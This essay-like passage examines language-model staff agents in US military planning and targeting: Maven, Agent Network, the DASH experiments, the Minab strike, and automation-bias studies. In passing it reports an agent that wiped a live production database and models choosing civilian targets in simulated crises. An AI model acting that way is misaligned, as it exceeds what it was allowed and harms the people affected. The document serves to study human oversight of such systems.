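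Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use a different, economic argument to question the common claim that replacing soldiers with AI will speed up combat. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a lorry carries rockets. Judgement means deciding what matters and how much, such as whether stopping the rockets is worth the risk to a nearby farmhouse. When a good becomes cheaper, people want more of whatever goes with it, as cheaper bread increases the demand for butter. AI makes prediction easier, so it should likewise make judgement more valuable. A clever enemy will also try to change the problem that the AI has learned to solve.

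*Artificial Intelligence in War* allows an exception where people can specify the judgement in advance. A commander who can say exactly which conditions call for which action can make the judgement once and let a machine apply it many times. The paper predicts full automation of many tasks in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear, but suggests this is rare in combat. Language models have since widened the exception, because they accept goals in ordinary sentences. The commander still has to foresee what will matter, and the paper gives good reasons to think this is hard in war.

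*Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay's longer article, adds that war may not provide the data and clear judgement that AI needs. This fits badly with Lacey's forecast but quite well with Hill and Gerras's. If every additional prediction needs a person to judge it, and the number of officers stays the same, judgement becomes more valuable and scarcer. An army may respond by training more reviewers and limiting the number of items they review, or it may go without the judgement, especially if the loss doesn't show up until much later.

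### What wargames and experiments have found

The advocates' best recent evidence that plans can be made much faster without being worse comes from DASH-3, which the US Air Force held in the autumn of 2025 with personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. People took about 19 minutes to produce plans, 48% of which were viable. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI tools needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

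In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, listed several caveats. The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. The participants worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks and data. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the briefing material so that its software could use it. Generating options is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of how to produce an executable plan, so cutting it from 19 minutes to one saves 18 minutes but doesn't shorten the other 12 steps.

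The software did less well in DASH-2, a few months earlier. The Department of War said it was about as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that some of the AI's plans would not have worked, and that the errors were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Both statements can be true, since people also make unworkable plans. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools, and one correction to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The tools are likely to keep improving, but subtle errors take longer to find than obvious ones, so the errors that remain may need more review time.

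A plan produced quickly by AI can slow a staff down if it is flawed. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked an AI system, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits, and the team built on it for half an hour before noticing. Even then, one member defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and much stronger models have appeared since GPT-4o. A better model would probably have noticed the resource limits, but the team might well have been more willing to defer to it.

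These trials do not show whether the faster side wins. In DASH-2 the Air Force measured the speed, number and quality of plans, but a good plan delivered early can still lose to an opponent who does something unexpected. The War College game could be won or lost, but it was only one game.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the US research organisation RAND, found that the speed of autonomous systems on both sides of a wargame led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, so an opponent could read a switch to automatic as a threat. The game dealt with autonomous systems in the field, not with staff agents, whose drafts do nothing until someone approves them. It is still relevant to staffs that shorten or drop that approval to keep up with an enemy, because review also gives either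 side time to notice a misunderstanding.

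## What do staff agents do today, and what may they do unasked?

As of late 2026, American staff agents sort reports, propose options and draft orders, sometimes without being asked. By every official account, a person still decides on each strike. One intelligence agency already sends out some products without anyone looking at them first. Much less is public about whether agents may take intermediate steps, such as changing a target's file or redirecting a drone.

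The table covers the main systems in use or on trial. Some of them may not use language models at all.

| System | Reads | Can produce or change | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | intelligence and operational systems | options for commanders | the commander |
| Maven Smart System | sensor feeds, documents, positions of forces | target labels, ranked weapons, strike orders | the user who orders the strike |
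| Thunderforge | operational data | draft plans and orders, simulated battles | planners and their commander |
| Agents built on GenAI.mil | whatever the builder connects | depends on the tools | depends on the set-up |
| Brigade trial at Fort Polk | higher orders, transcripts | draft orders and timetables | section chiefs, then the commander |
| Ivy Sting exercises | sensor data | target nominations | the commander |
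| Air Force experiments | simulated battle data | options inside a simulation | battle managers |
| Machine-generated imagery intelligence | satellite and other imagery | finished products, sent to readers | nobody before release |

### Agent Network

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the project with the US Pacific, Southern and European Commands. The contractors include Palantir, the data company behind Maven, and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents. MeriTalk reports that, under human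 supervision, the agents will support work including operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making.

The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is clear about strikes but less clear about smaller actions, such as moving a sensor or adding a report to a target's file, which might not count as selecting a target.

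Once a person has set up continuous scanning, agents scan and bring things to the commander without being asked again. Suppose 500 reports arrive in an hour and the agents turn four into options. The commander decides on all four, but perhaps no person has judged the other 496. Human analysts also set most reports aside, but at least one person has thought about each report or knows that it is still unread.

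The announcement is mostly in the future tense. It promises testing and oversight "throughout development and fielding", so a launch in June does not mean all three commands were relying on the agents by then.

### The strategy behind it

Agent Network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the AI strategy memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, issued on 9 January 2026. The Department of War (2026) says the project develops agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This is compatible with the June statement, though it sounds bolder, because software can support an officer who is carrying out a strike without making the decision for her.

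The memorandum's incentives may matter more than that phrase. Hegseth writes that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how reliably an AI does what its users intend. Each project must report monthly how quickly it deploys tools and how long an operational cycle takes. Later funding depends largely on how much the tools are used and how they affect the mission. The memorandum does not require a measure of how carefully people review the tools' output.

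Once agents do the preparation, review can take up most of the cycle. A project leader who must report a shorter cycle every month therefore has a reason to cut review, even if nobody orders it. The measure of mission effect could discourage this if it counts mistakes, but targeting mistakes may take months to discover, while the cycle time is known immediately.

Hegseth also wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release. Replacing the model could change what an agent proposes even if its permissions stay the same. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in which language models chose military actions for the countries involved. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Google's Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, and neither had been adapted for military work, so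 these results are weak evidence about current systems. The difference between the two models is still a good reason to test each replacement before a staff gets it, and a 30-day deadline leaves little time for testing.

### Maven Smart System

Among publicly known systems, Maven is the one in which language models come closest to a strike order. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes how Maven works based on public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents. Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command in 2024 and has since added more.

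In the demonstrations, image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target in satellite or drone footage. A user selects the target. The system then offers weapons that could reach it, with the time to strike, distance and fuel for each. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next. The transfers were slow and tedious, and many of those people may have only copied coordinates. But each transfer gave someone a chance to look at the target and notice a mistake, and a single system removes those chances along with the delay.

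Image recognition is an older technology than the language models that Maven now includes. CSIS names three tools that use them:

- Maven Threads answers questions about documents that a user uploads.
- Maven Agent Studio provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information and tools.
- Maven Logic lets users build and release functions that call a language model, without writing code.

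A former technology chief for Maven said that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official said they made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Lacey's forecast of fully automated war reverses the two figures, with the tenfold gain coming from the language model. An official's estimate is weak evidence for either version.

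Anthropic's Claude was the only language model in Maven when CSIS wrote. By then, the Pentagon had ordered its contractors to remove Claude, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. CSIS could not establish which company's model would replace it.

Maven has spread well beyond targeting. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), it is used by all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. Stanley wants it to cover supplies, unit readiness and budgets too, partly because the war with Iran showed the need to plan against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2025) announced a licence that gives every Marine access to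 Maven, including those in tactical units.

Putting supplies and targets in one system makes it easier to see that a planned strike would use the last of a scarce type of missile. But an agent with write access for a harmless purpose, such as correcting stock levels, could then affect which weapons the system offers for a strike.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is a planning system for large headquarters. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, awarded the work in March 2025 to a team of Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft. Drinkall says the system is meant to read large amounts of operational data, draft plans and orders, and play out courses of action in automated wargames. The design includes human approval. On the ladder of authority, Thunderforge recommends and drafts.

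*Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary from October, gives the most specific claim about its performance. It reports that an outside research organisation, which it does not name, found that planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster, with work at least as good as that of control groups. The summary also describes an eBook by Scale AI, and the company advertises the same figure in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, so the figure is best treated as the vendor's.

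The advertised saving is 36% of "strategic and operational planning time". That is a larger claim than a 36% saving on mission analysis, which is only the step of planning in which a staff works out what its orders require and what stands in the way. If mission analysis took six hours of a 24-hour planning cycle, a 36% saving would cut about two hours, or 9% of the cycle.

Agents may save even more time on simulation. *Media Monitor* reports that specialists used to spend weeks coding a scenario that agents can now build in hours. A staff could then test a plan that it would previously have sent out untested, which is one of the better arguments for staff agents.

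### Agents that staff build for themselves

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's own portal for commercial AI. It began with Google's Gemini. In September 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT and Grok. The platform reached 1.5 million users in about six months, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026).

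Those users also build agents. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) cites a Pentagon statement of 1 May that people had already deployed hundreds of thousands of them. Many may be little more than a saved set of instructions, and most probably do office work, such as sorting leave requests, which doesn't threaten anyone's judgement about a target.

It is hard to know which agents are the exceptions that could alter a live operational system. If only one in a thousand could (an invented proportion), 200,000 agents would include 200 of them. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, a defence intelligence security official said that staff had many opportunities to build their own agents, but that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge. The article concludes that governing them all will be nearly impossible. In the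 same article, Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, mentioned a company whose agent had wiped a live production database.

On a large programme such as Agent Network, the department can set permissions centrally and test them. With agents that staff build themselves, delegation may begin when a sergeant connects one to a shared database to save an hour a day. He does not think he has given it any authority, but it can now change records that other people use.

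### Where a brigade kept AI out

The three captains' article for the Modern War Institute on the exercise at Fort Polk gives the fullest account of staff work with AI at a lower level. Their brigade produced three complete operations orders in about 23 hours each and sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of receiving its own orders, both faster than most brigades manage. A warning order lets units start preparing before the full plan is ready.

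AI helped most with clerical work. Besides turning the plans officer's talk into a draft order, it pulled tasks, limits and deadlines out of the division's order and drafted parts of the mission analysis. Whenever the plan changed, it updated the timetables and other products to match. The executive officer also had it write hard questions for the staff, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

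The plans officer worked out courses of action at the map with the commander and the operations officer, and the staff did not ask the AI for any. The captains consider this the most important finding of the exercise, because choosing a course of action means deciding where to concentrate force and which risks to take. The staff also kept AI away from the commander's intent, fires and signatures.

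No regulation required the captains to draw the line there, as they acknowledge. They regard these decisions as the commander's responsibility, and they urge brigades to write the limits into standing procedures before operations put pressure on them. A more tired brigade with the same tools could draw the line elsewhere. The captains also worked on an unclassified network that nobody was attacking. In combat, their tools might have lost their connection, and the staff could not have delegated work to them until it was restored.

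The Army's Ivy Sting exercises use AI closer to the decision to fire. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes how the 4th Infantry Division trained models to search sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviews each nomination and decides whether to order a fire mission. These may well be image-recognition models rather than language models. But the commander, like someone approving a staff agent's draft, receives a finished proposal and has limited time to check what it is based on.

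Army leaders told Heininger that they want "human decisions at machine speed". Hardware is one obstacle, because units near the front have little computing power or storage. Large headquarters have nearly unlimited amounts of both, so the most capable agents will probably reach higher staffs first.

### The Air Force experiments

In its DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, the Air Force has tried what the brigade refused to do. Software companies spend about two weeks building tools alongside the people who would use them. In the first experiment, according to ExecutiveGov, battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools to set a baseline, and the organisers then measured what AI added.

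In the second experiment, DASH-2, AI tools gave recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Breaking Defense's figures for the same experiment, ten plans against three, imply only about three times as many. The number evidently depends on how one counts options, and two that differ by a few minutes of flight time may not be worth counting separately.

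DASH-3 moved on to whole courses of action, such as getting a bomber to its target with support from refuelling, jamming and surveillance. Six companies and one in-house team took part. The U.S. Air Force publicised that 97% of plans were viable, but that figure is for the best tool alone. Comparing that tool with people is relevant because a buyer can choose it, but the comparison does not show how the average tool did.

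The simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. This matters because some of DASH-2's subtle errors involved sensors that were wrong for the weather. The organisers watched for hallucinations, in which a language model makes something up, and saw none. One lieutenant said that her trust in the system increased because some of its outputs were "about 80% solutions", which is a sensible response if she has time to complete them.

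A brigade's plan also differs in kind from an Air Force course of action. Fuel, range and timing largely determine whether a bomber's route will work, and software can calculate all three. Whether an infantry battalion should hold a ridge depends more on what the enemy commander is thinking. So the Air Force's results don't refute the captains, but they suggest that the clerical part of planning is larger in some services than in others.

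In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools into a chain. One identified and categorised objects in incoming information, a second matched them with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes a captain who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time. His estimate is the best available figure because the Air Force was still analysing its data.

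Chaining tools makes errors more likely and harder for a reviewer to catch. If each of three tools is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 86% of the time. An officer who sees only the finished courses of action may find nothing wrong with them, because the second and third tools have correctly planned an attack on something that the first tool misidentified. She would have to check the original sensor data to catch the error, which takes much of the time that the chain saved.

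Ohlund, who directs the experiments, compared the software's job to that of a good staff officer. An air battle manager has no authority over space or cyber operations, he said, but is expected to package the options for the general who does. The experiments were simulated, so a bad tasking moved no real aircraft. But in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an Air Force officer explains that the framework is designed to move proven tools onto classified networks for actual operations. Tucker (2026) reports in *Will airmen trust AI?* that the Air Force will also need new doctrine, training and permissions before its leaders and operators are comfortable with agents.

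### Products that no person has checked

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps for the US government, has gone further than any of these trials in one respect, by circulating some intelligence that is entirely machine-generated. In Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, says no human takes part in sending these products out. A label shows whether a machine analysed the image, distributed the result, or did both.

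This counts as autonomous execution, although probably not by a language model, and the product's readers sometimes include the president. It is also fairly cautious. The product contains information but no orders, the label invites questions, and Whitworth wanted a person to double-check the machine in targeting, warning of attacks and safety of navigation.

The label works only if a person reads it. An agent that scans intelligence systems could take in a machine-generated report and turn it into an option for a commander. Unless the agent copies the label into that option, the commander would have no sign that he is the first person to consider any of it. It is not public whether Agent Network uses the agency's unreviewed products.

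Agents may move into cyber defence next. By October 2026, Army Cyber Command's Task Force Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of agents. DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) lists network analysts and analytic support among the roles. The team is only a design so far, and the important detail will be whether its agents can disconnect a computer or only recommend it.

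### Other countries

Most of the firm evidence is American. Drinkall found the same when he reviewed military uses of language models in 2025, and focused on the United States because it publishes the most about its contracts and intentions. He noted that Britain had tried language models in training simulations and in tools that combine intelligence from several sources, and that China treats AI in military planning as a national priority. Neither fact shows what an agent in a British or Chinese headquarters may do without approval.

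*Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article and so a weaker source, reports that NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and planned to start using it in the alliance's operational command within 30 days. The article also describes a British partnership with Palantir, announced in September 2025, to develop AI for military decisions and targeting, with opportunities worth up to £750 million over five years. Allies that buy the same software may also inherit its default permissions, unless each of them changes them.

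Ukraine and Israel have more recent experience of fast, data-driven targeting than most NATO members, and both may well use language models in their headquarters. But software that recognises a tank or scores a suspect is not a staff agent, so reports of AI targeting in those wars do not show what language models are allowed to do there. Either country could also be using staff agents without any published contracts for them.

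### Do language models task weapons?

Public evidence indicates that Maven's users can order strikes from it and that language models run inside it. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that the system had integrated Claude and was widely used in operations against Iran. As recently as October 2025, Drinkall could only infer that Maven used language models.

The connection between the two is not public. In the most cautious arrangement, the language model answers an analyst's question in text, and the analyst finds the target on the map and fills in the strike request herself. In a second, the model fills in the request and an officer approves it. In a third, a function built with a tool such as Maven Logic passes the model's output straight to the next step, and a person sees it only at the end. Palantir's published demonstrations come closest to the second. In a 2023 demonstration of planned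 features, not a working system, an analyst asks an assistant for courses of action and then uses the same window to move parts of the plan forward.

Outsiders are unlikely to find out which arrangement a headquarters uses. Eight companies have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified networks. *Drawing the Line* notes that a language model can enter a military system as a plug-in or a small component, without anyone buying it as a weapon. It adds that secrecy clauses may stop the companies from explaining how the military uses their models. Even some members of Congress struggle to get the technical details.

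The official assurance that agents do not select or strike targets would be true of all three arrangements, as long as an officer approves each request in the second and third. But the officer's work would be quite different in each. In the first she has to put the strike together herself, while in the third she may not see a target until only her approval is left.

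## Do people keep checking when the machine sets the pace?

Several kinds of evidence suggest that people check less once a machine produces work faster than they can read it. Israeli intelligence officers have described approving names in about 20 seconds each, and American officials say staff skipped checks before missiles hit a school in Iran. Experiments and data from software companies also suggest that people check less, though in software this has not always led to more mistakes. None of this evidence directly measures how carefully officers read a staff agent's drafts in war.

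### Twenty seconds a name

*'Lavender'* (Abraham 2024), an article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, is the best-known account and draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described Lavender as a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. At its peak, they said, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Lavender was not a language model, but the officer who approved its targets had much the same job as one who approves a staff agent's target nominations.

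One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and handling dozens a day. The main check was whether the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. The officer claimed to have added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

According to the interviews, intelligence staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found Lavender right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons or the raw intelligence behind each name. If the same rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong, and confirming that a target was male would have caught few of those errors.

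The Israeli military denies much of this. In a statement to the Guardian, it said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Both accounts could be partly right if some officers skipped the examinations that the directives required, but they still disagree about whether software rated people. The accounts of six anonymous officers also can't establish how typical a 20-second check was.

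A shortage of time does not fully explain such short reviews. If "dozens" meant 60 names a day, checking them all took 20 minutes. One person working full time could give 20 seconds to each of the 37,000 names in about five weeks, so a large intelligence service could have spent much longer on each. The officers also said that superiors demanded more targets and that they had permission to accept the lists. If they are right, the army kept the approval step but stopped requiring most of the judgement it had involved. That is close to formally delegating the decision to the machine, although a person still approved each name.

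### Two thousand targets in four days

The figures from the war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, are much larger. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in a sworn declaration that AI had helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

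Stanley's figure works out to one target every 173 seconds. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports a faster pace on the first day, with more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

People review targets in parallel, so they could have spent more than 173 seconds on each one even at this strike rate. If 20 reviewers were on duty around the clock (an invented number), 2,000 targets in 96 hours would leave about 58 minutes for one reviewer to check each target. Staffs had also prepared many of the targets before the war, so they could have done some of the checking months or years earlier.

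Other factors make the real review time shorter than this calculation suggests. The figure covers only the targets the force struck. If the reviewers rejected one target for every one they approved, the 58 minutes would fall to 29. If two people had to look at each target, the time would halve again.

The strike rate limits how long a commander can spend on each target if he wants to approve every one personally. He would have 173 seconds per target if he never slept, and 115 if he took eight hours off a day. If he instead approved whole lists or let subordinates decide, who reads the individual files would matter more than whose name is on the order.

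Preparation before a war helps less with targets that appear during it. General Michael Kurilla, who previously led US Central Command, said the command had built a system to "dynamically prosecute over a thousand targets every 24 hours". Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that as the military collected more data, it needed more people to review and approve targets. Neither Kurilla's figure nor Stanley's came with the number of reviewers, so outsiders cannot calculate how many minutes reviewers spend on each target.

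Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions". Sources familiar with the operations told Lyngaas that tools such as Claude had sifted data and flagged potential targets for commanders. Both statements can be true, but they don't show how much checking commanders did before approving a flagged target.

Even before AI, staffs did not read everything. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that they had left a lot of information "on the floor" because they lacked analysts. Software that processes the neglected material could turn up evidence against striking a target as well as for it. But if it mainly adds targets, the analysts will have more to check.

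### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Torpey (2026) in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. Iranian officials gave a total of at least 175.

The school had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian base, which US forces were attacking. The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation found the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Times also points out that no other country in the conflict uses Tomahawks.

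Officials who spoke to reporters about an unreleased inquiry provided most of the further detail. They said the site had visibly changed years earlier. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, describes a playground, and walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.

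An analyst noticed the change as early as 2019 but recorded it in a tool that did not connect to the main targeting database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The mistake therefore began long before there was any time pressure.

The site was probably a deliberate target. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that it would have been on a list the United States had compiled over decades, under the scrutiny of military lawyers, and that people would have reviewed the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. This account comes from former military leaders describing how the process normally works, so it is better evidence of what staff should have done than of what they did.

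Reporters have given two accounts of what went wrong with the later checks. In the first, the Pentagon's target-development platform issued repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and officials ignored them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

In the second, which Bloomberg published in September, officials said that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. In CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster's summary of the American reporting, a Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

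These accounts are hard to reconcile, because in one people ignored warnings and in the other they relied on warnings that did not come. They could both be true if the alerts were in a different program from Maven, or if they reached different people. If the second account is right, some staff relied on Maven for a check that its maker did not think it was supposed to perform. An officer could then have approved the target believing that something had already checked the age of the intelligence, and the file would still show an approval at every stage.

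### Did speed or AI cause it?

Language models may have had little to do with this strike. *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* (heise online) reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked whether AI had any role.

Crootof's *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) compares Minab with earlier American strikes in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. These examples are good evidence that a military can make terrible targeting mistakes without language models, but they don't establish whether relying on software makes such mistakes more common.

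Chennamkulath's summary of the Bloomberg investigation lists compressed timelines among the causes, so the officials evidently thought haste mattered. But the staff may have had more time than the strike rate suggests. Suppose an analyst needs an hour to compare one prepared target with recent images. Checking the first day's 1,000 targets would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week, and they could do it before the war. Checking all 13,000 over 38 days would take about 43 analysts on eight-hour shifts.

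The hour per target is a guess, and some targets would take much longer. Still, the United States could probably find 43 analysts. It also chose the day the war began and could have used the weeks before to check its list. If these estimates are right, the pressure at Minab came from the number of targets and the attacker's own timetable, unlike the pressure on a ship's crew with a missile seconds away.

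Better software might have prevented the strike. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, says some targeting experts favour an automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps. The system could then send anomalies to a person. An agent with access to both databases might well have found the analyst's 2019 note. But it would also have produced another alert, and according to CNN, staff were already ignoring alerts.

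The Pentagon has been slow to resolve any of this. On 19 May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff cites reports that investigators had submitted their work in April and that senior Pentagon leaders were still reviewing it. According to Egypt Independent, lawmakers said instead that Central Command had been holding on to the report. By late November the Pentagon had still not published the findings.

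Until it does, the claim of overreliance on AI rests on what unnamed officials told reporters. Some of them may prefer to blame a contractor's software, just as Palantir has a reason to blame the military's data.

Even a complete report on Minab would describe only one strike. To find out whether AI makes targeting more accurate or less, the military would have to compare strikes that used AI with strikes that did not. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether specific airstrikes had used AI, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If the spokesperson was right, the military cannot make that comparison.

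### What witnesses told Congress

On 16 September 2026, two days before Bloomberg published its investigation, a human rights body of the House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses doubted whether human approval was enough to ensure control. They said AI's growing role in identifying and recommending targets left people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that select and engage targets by themselves.

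The notice for the hearing, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, but none from the Pentagon. The witnesses' warning is a plausible argument about how speed affects review, but it includes no measurement of the effect.

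Steven Feldstein, the witness from Carnegie, also spoke to O'Connor for the November article. He said the military was using targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Former officials told O'Connor that the software had largely worked as programmed and that the people might be unable to keep up.

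This is compatible with what officials said about Minab. A program can work as its makers intended and still miss an old record if they didn't design it to look for one. Its users may not know which checks it performs, especially if it performs those checks well.

### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades by giving people a machine that is usually right and seeing what they do when it fails. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simple simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that announced events needing a response, and the rest had only the instruments. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it on the same events.

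People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not mention it, and a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation. If Central Command's staff did expect Maven to flag old intelligence, they made an omission error. A test that only gives officers bad recommendations and counts how many they reject would not detect omission errors.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied the second kind with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Some then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers.

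People with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to defer to its advice. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to it, and the bias towards deferring levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make a staff more trusting of the AI. But the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and officers who have trained to identify aircraft may have more confidence in their own judgement.

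*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, reports a harsher test. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as friend or enemy, then had to remember which was which and decide whether a simulated drone should fire. An AI agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, most people changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The images went by so quickly that people had good reason to doubt their memory, so taking advice was sensible, but they had no way to tell that this advice was random.

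Time pressure affects people differently. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) gave people logic puzzles with different kinds of AI help. A deadline changed how people used the help, and those who tended to over-rely on it behaved differently from the rest. A headquarters-wide average could therefore hide a few officers who approve almost everything.

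The broadest evidence comes from *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), in which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by how much of a task it took over, from gathering information to carrying out an action. More automation improved performance and reduced people's workload as long as it worked. When it failed, people who had been using more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

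The harm was greatest when automation moved from supplying information to selecting actions. For a staff agent, this is the step from informing an officer to recommending an option. An officer may therefore become less able to cope with a failure well before the agent has authority to act without her approval.

Trained professionals may do better than these results suggest. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator and did not find the expected pattern. Like a control-room crew, a military staff has procedures, experience and colleagues who can notice a mistake.

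Nuclear plant operators, however, spend years learning how one system behaves. The Pentagon wants to replace its models within 30 days of a new release, so an officer's experience with an agent may soon be out of date. Richard and colleagues argue that people can learn how far to rely on a system only if they have a defined baseline for its performance. An agent that stores what happened in earlier sessions may behave differently from week to week, even without an announced update.

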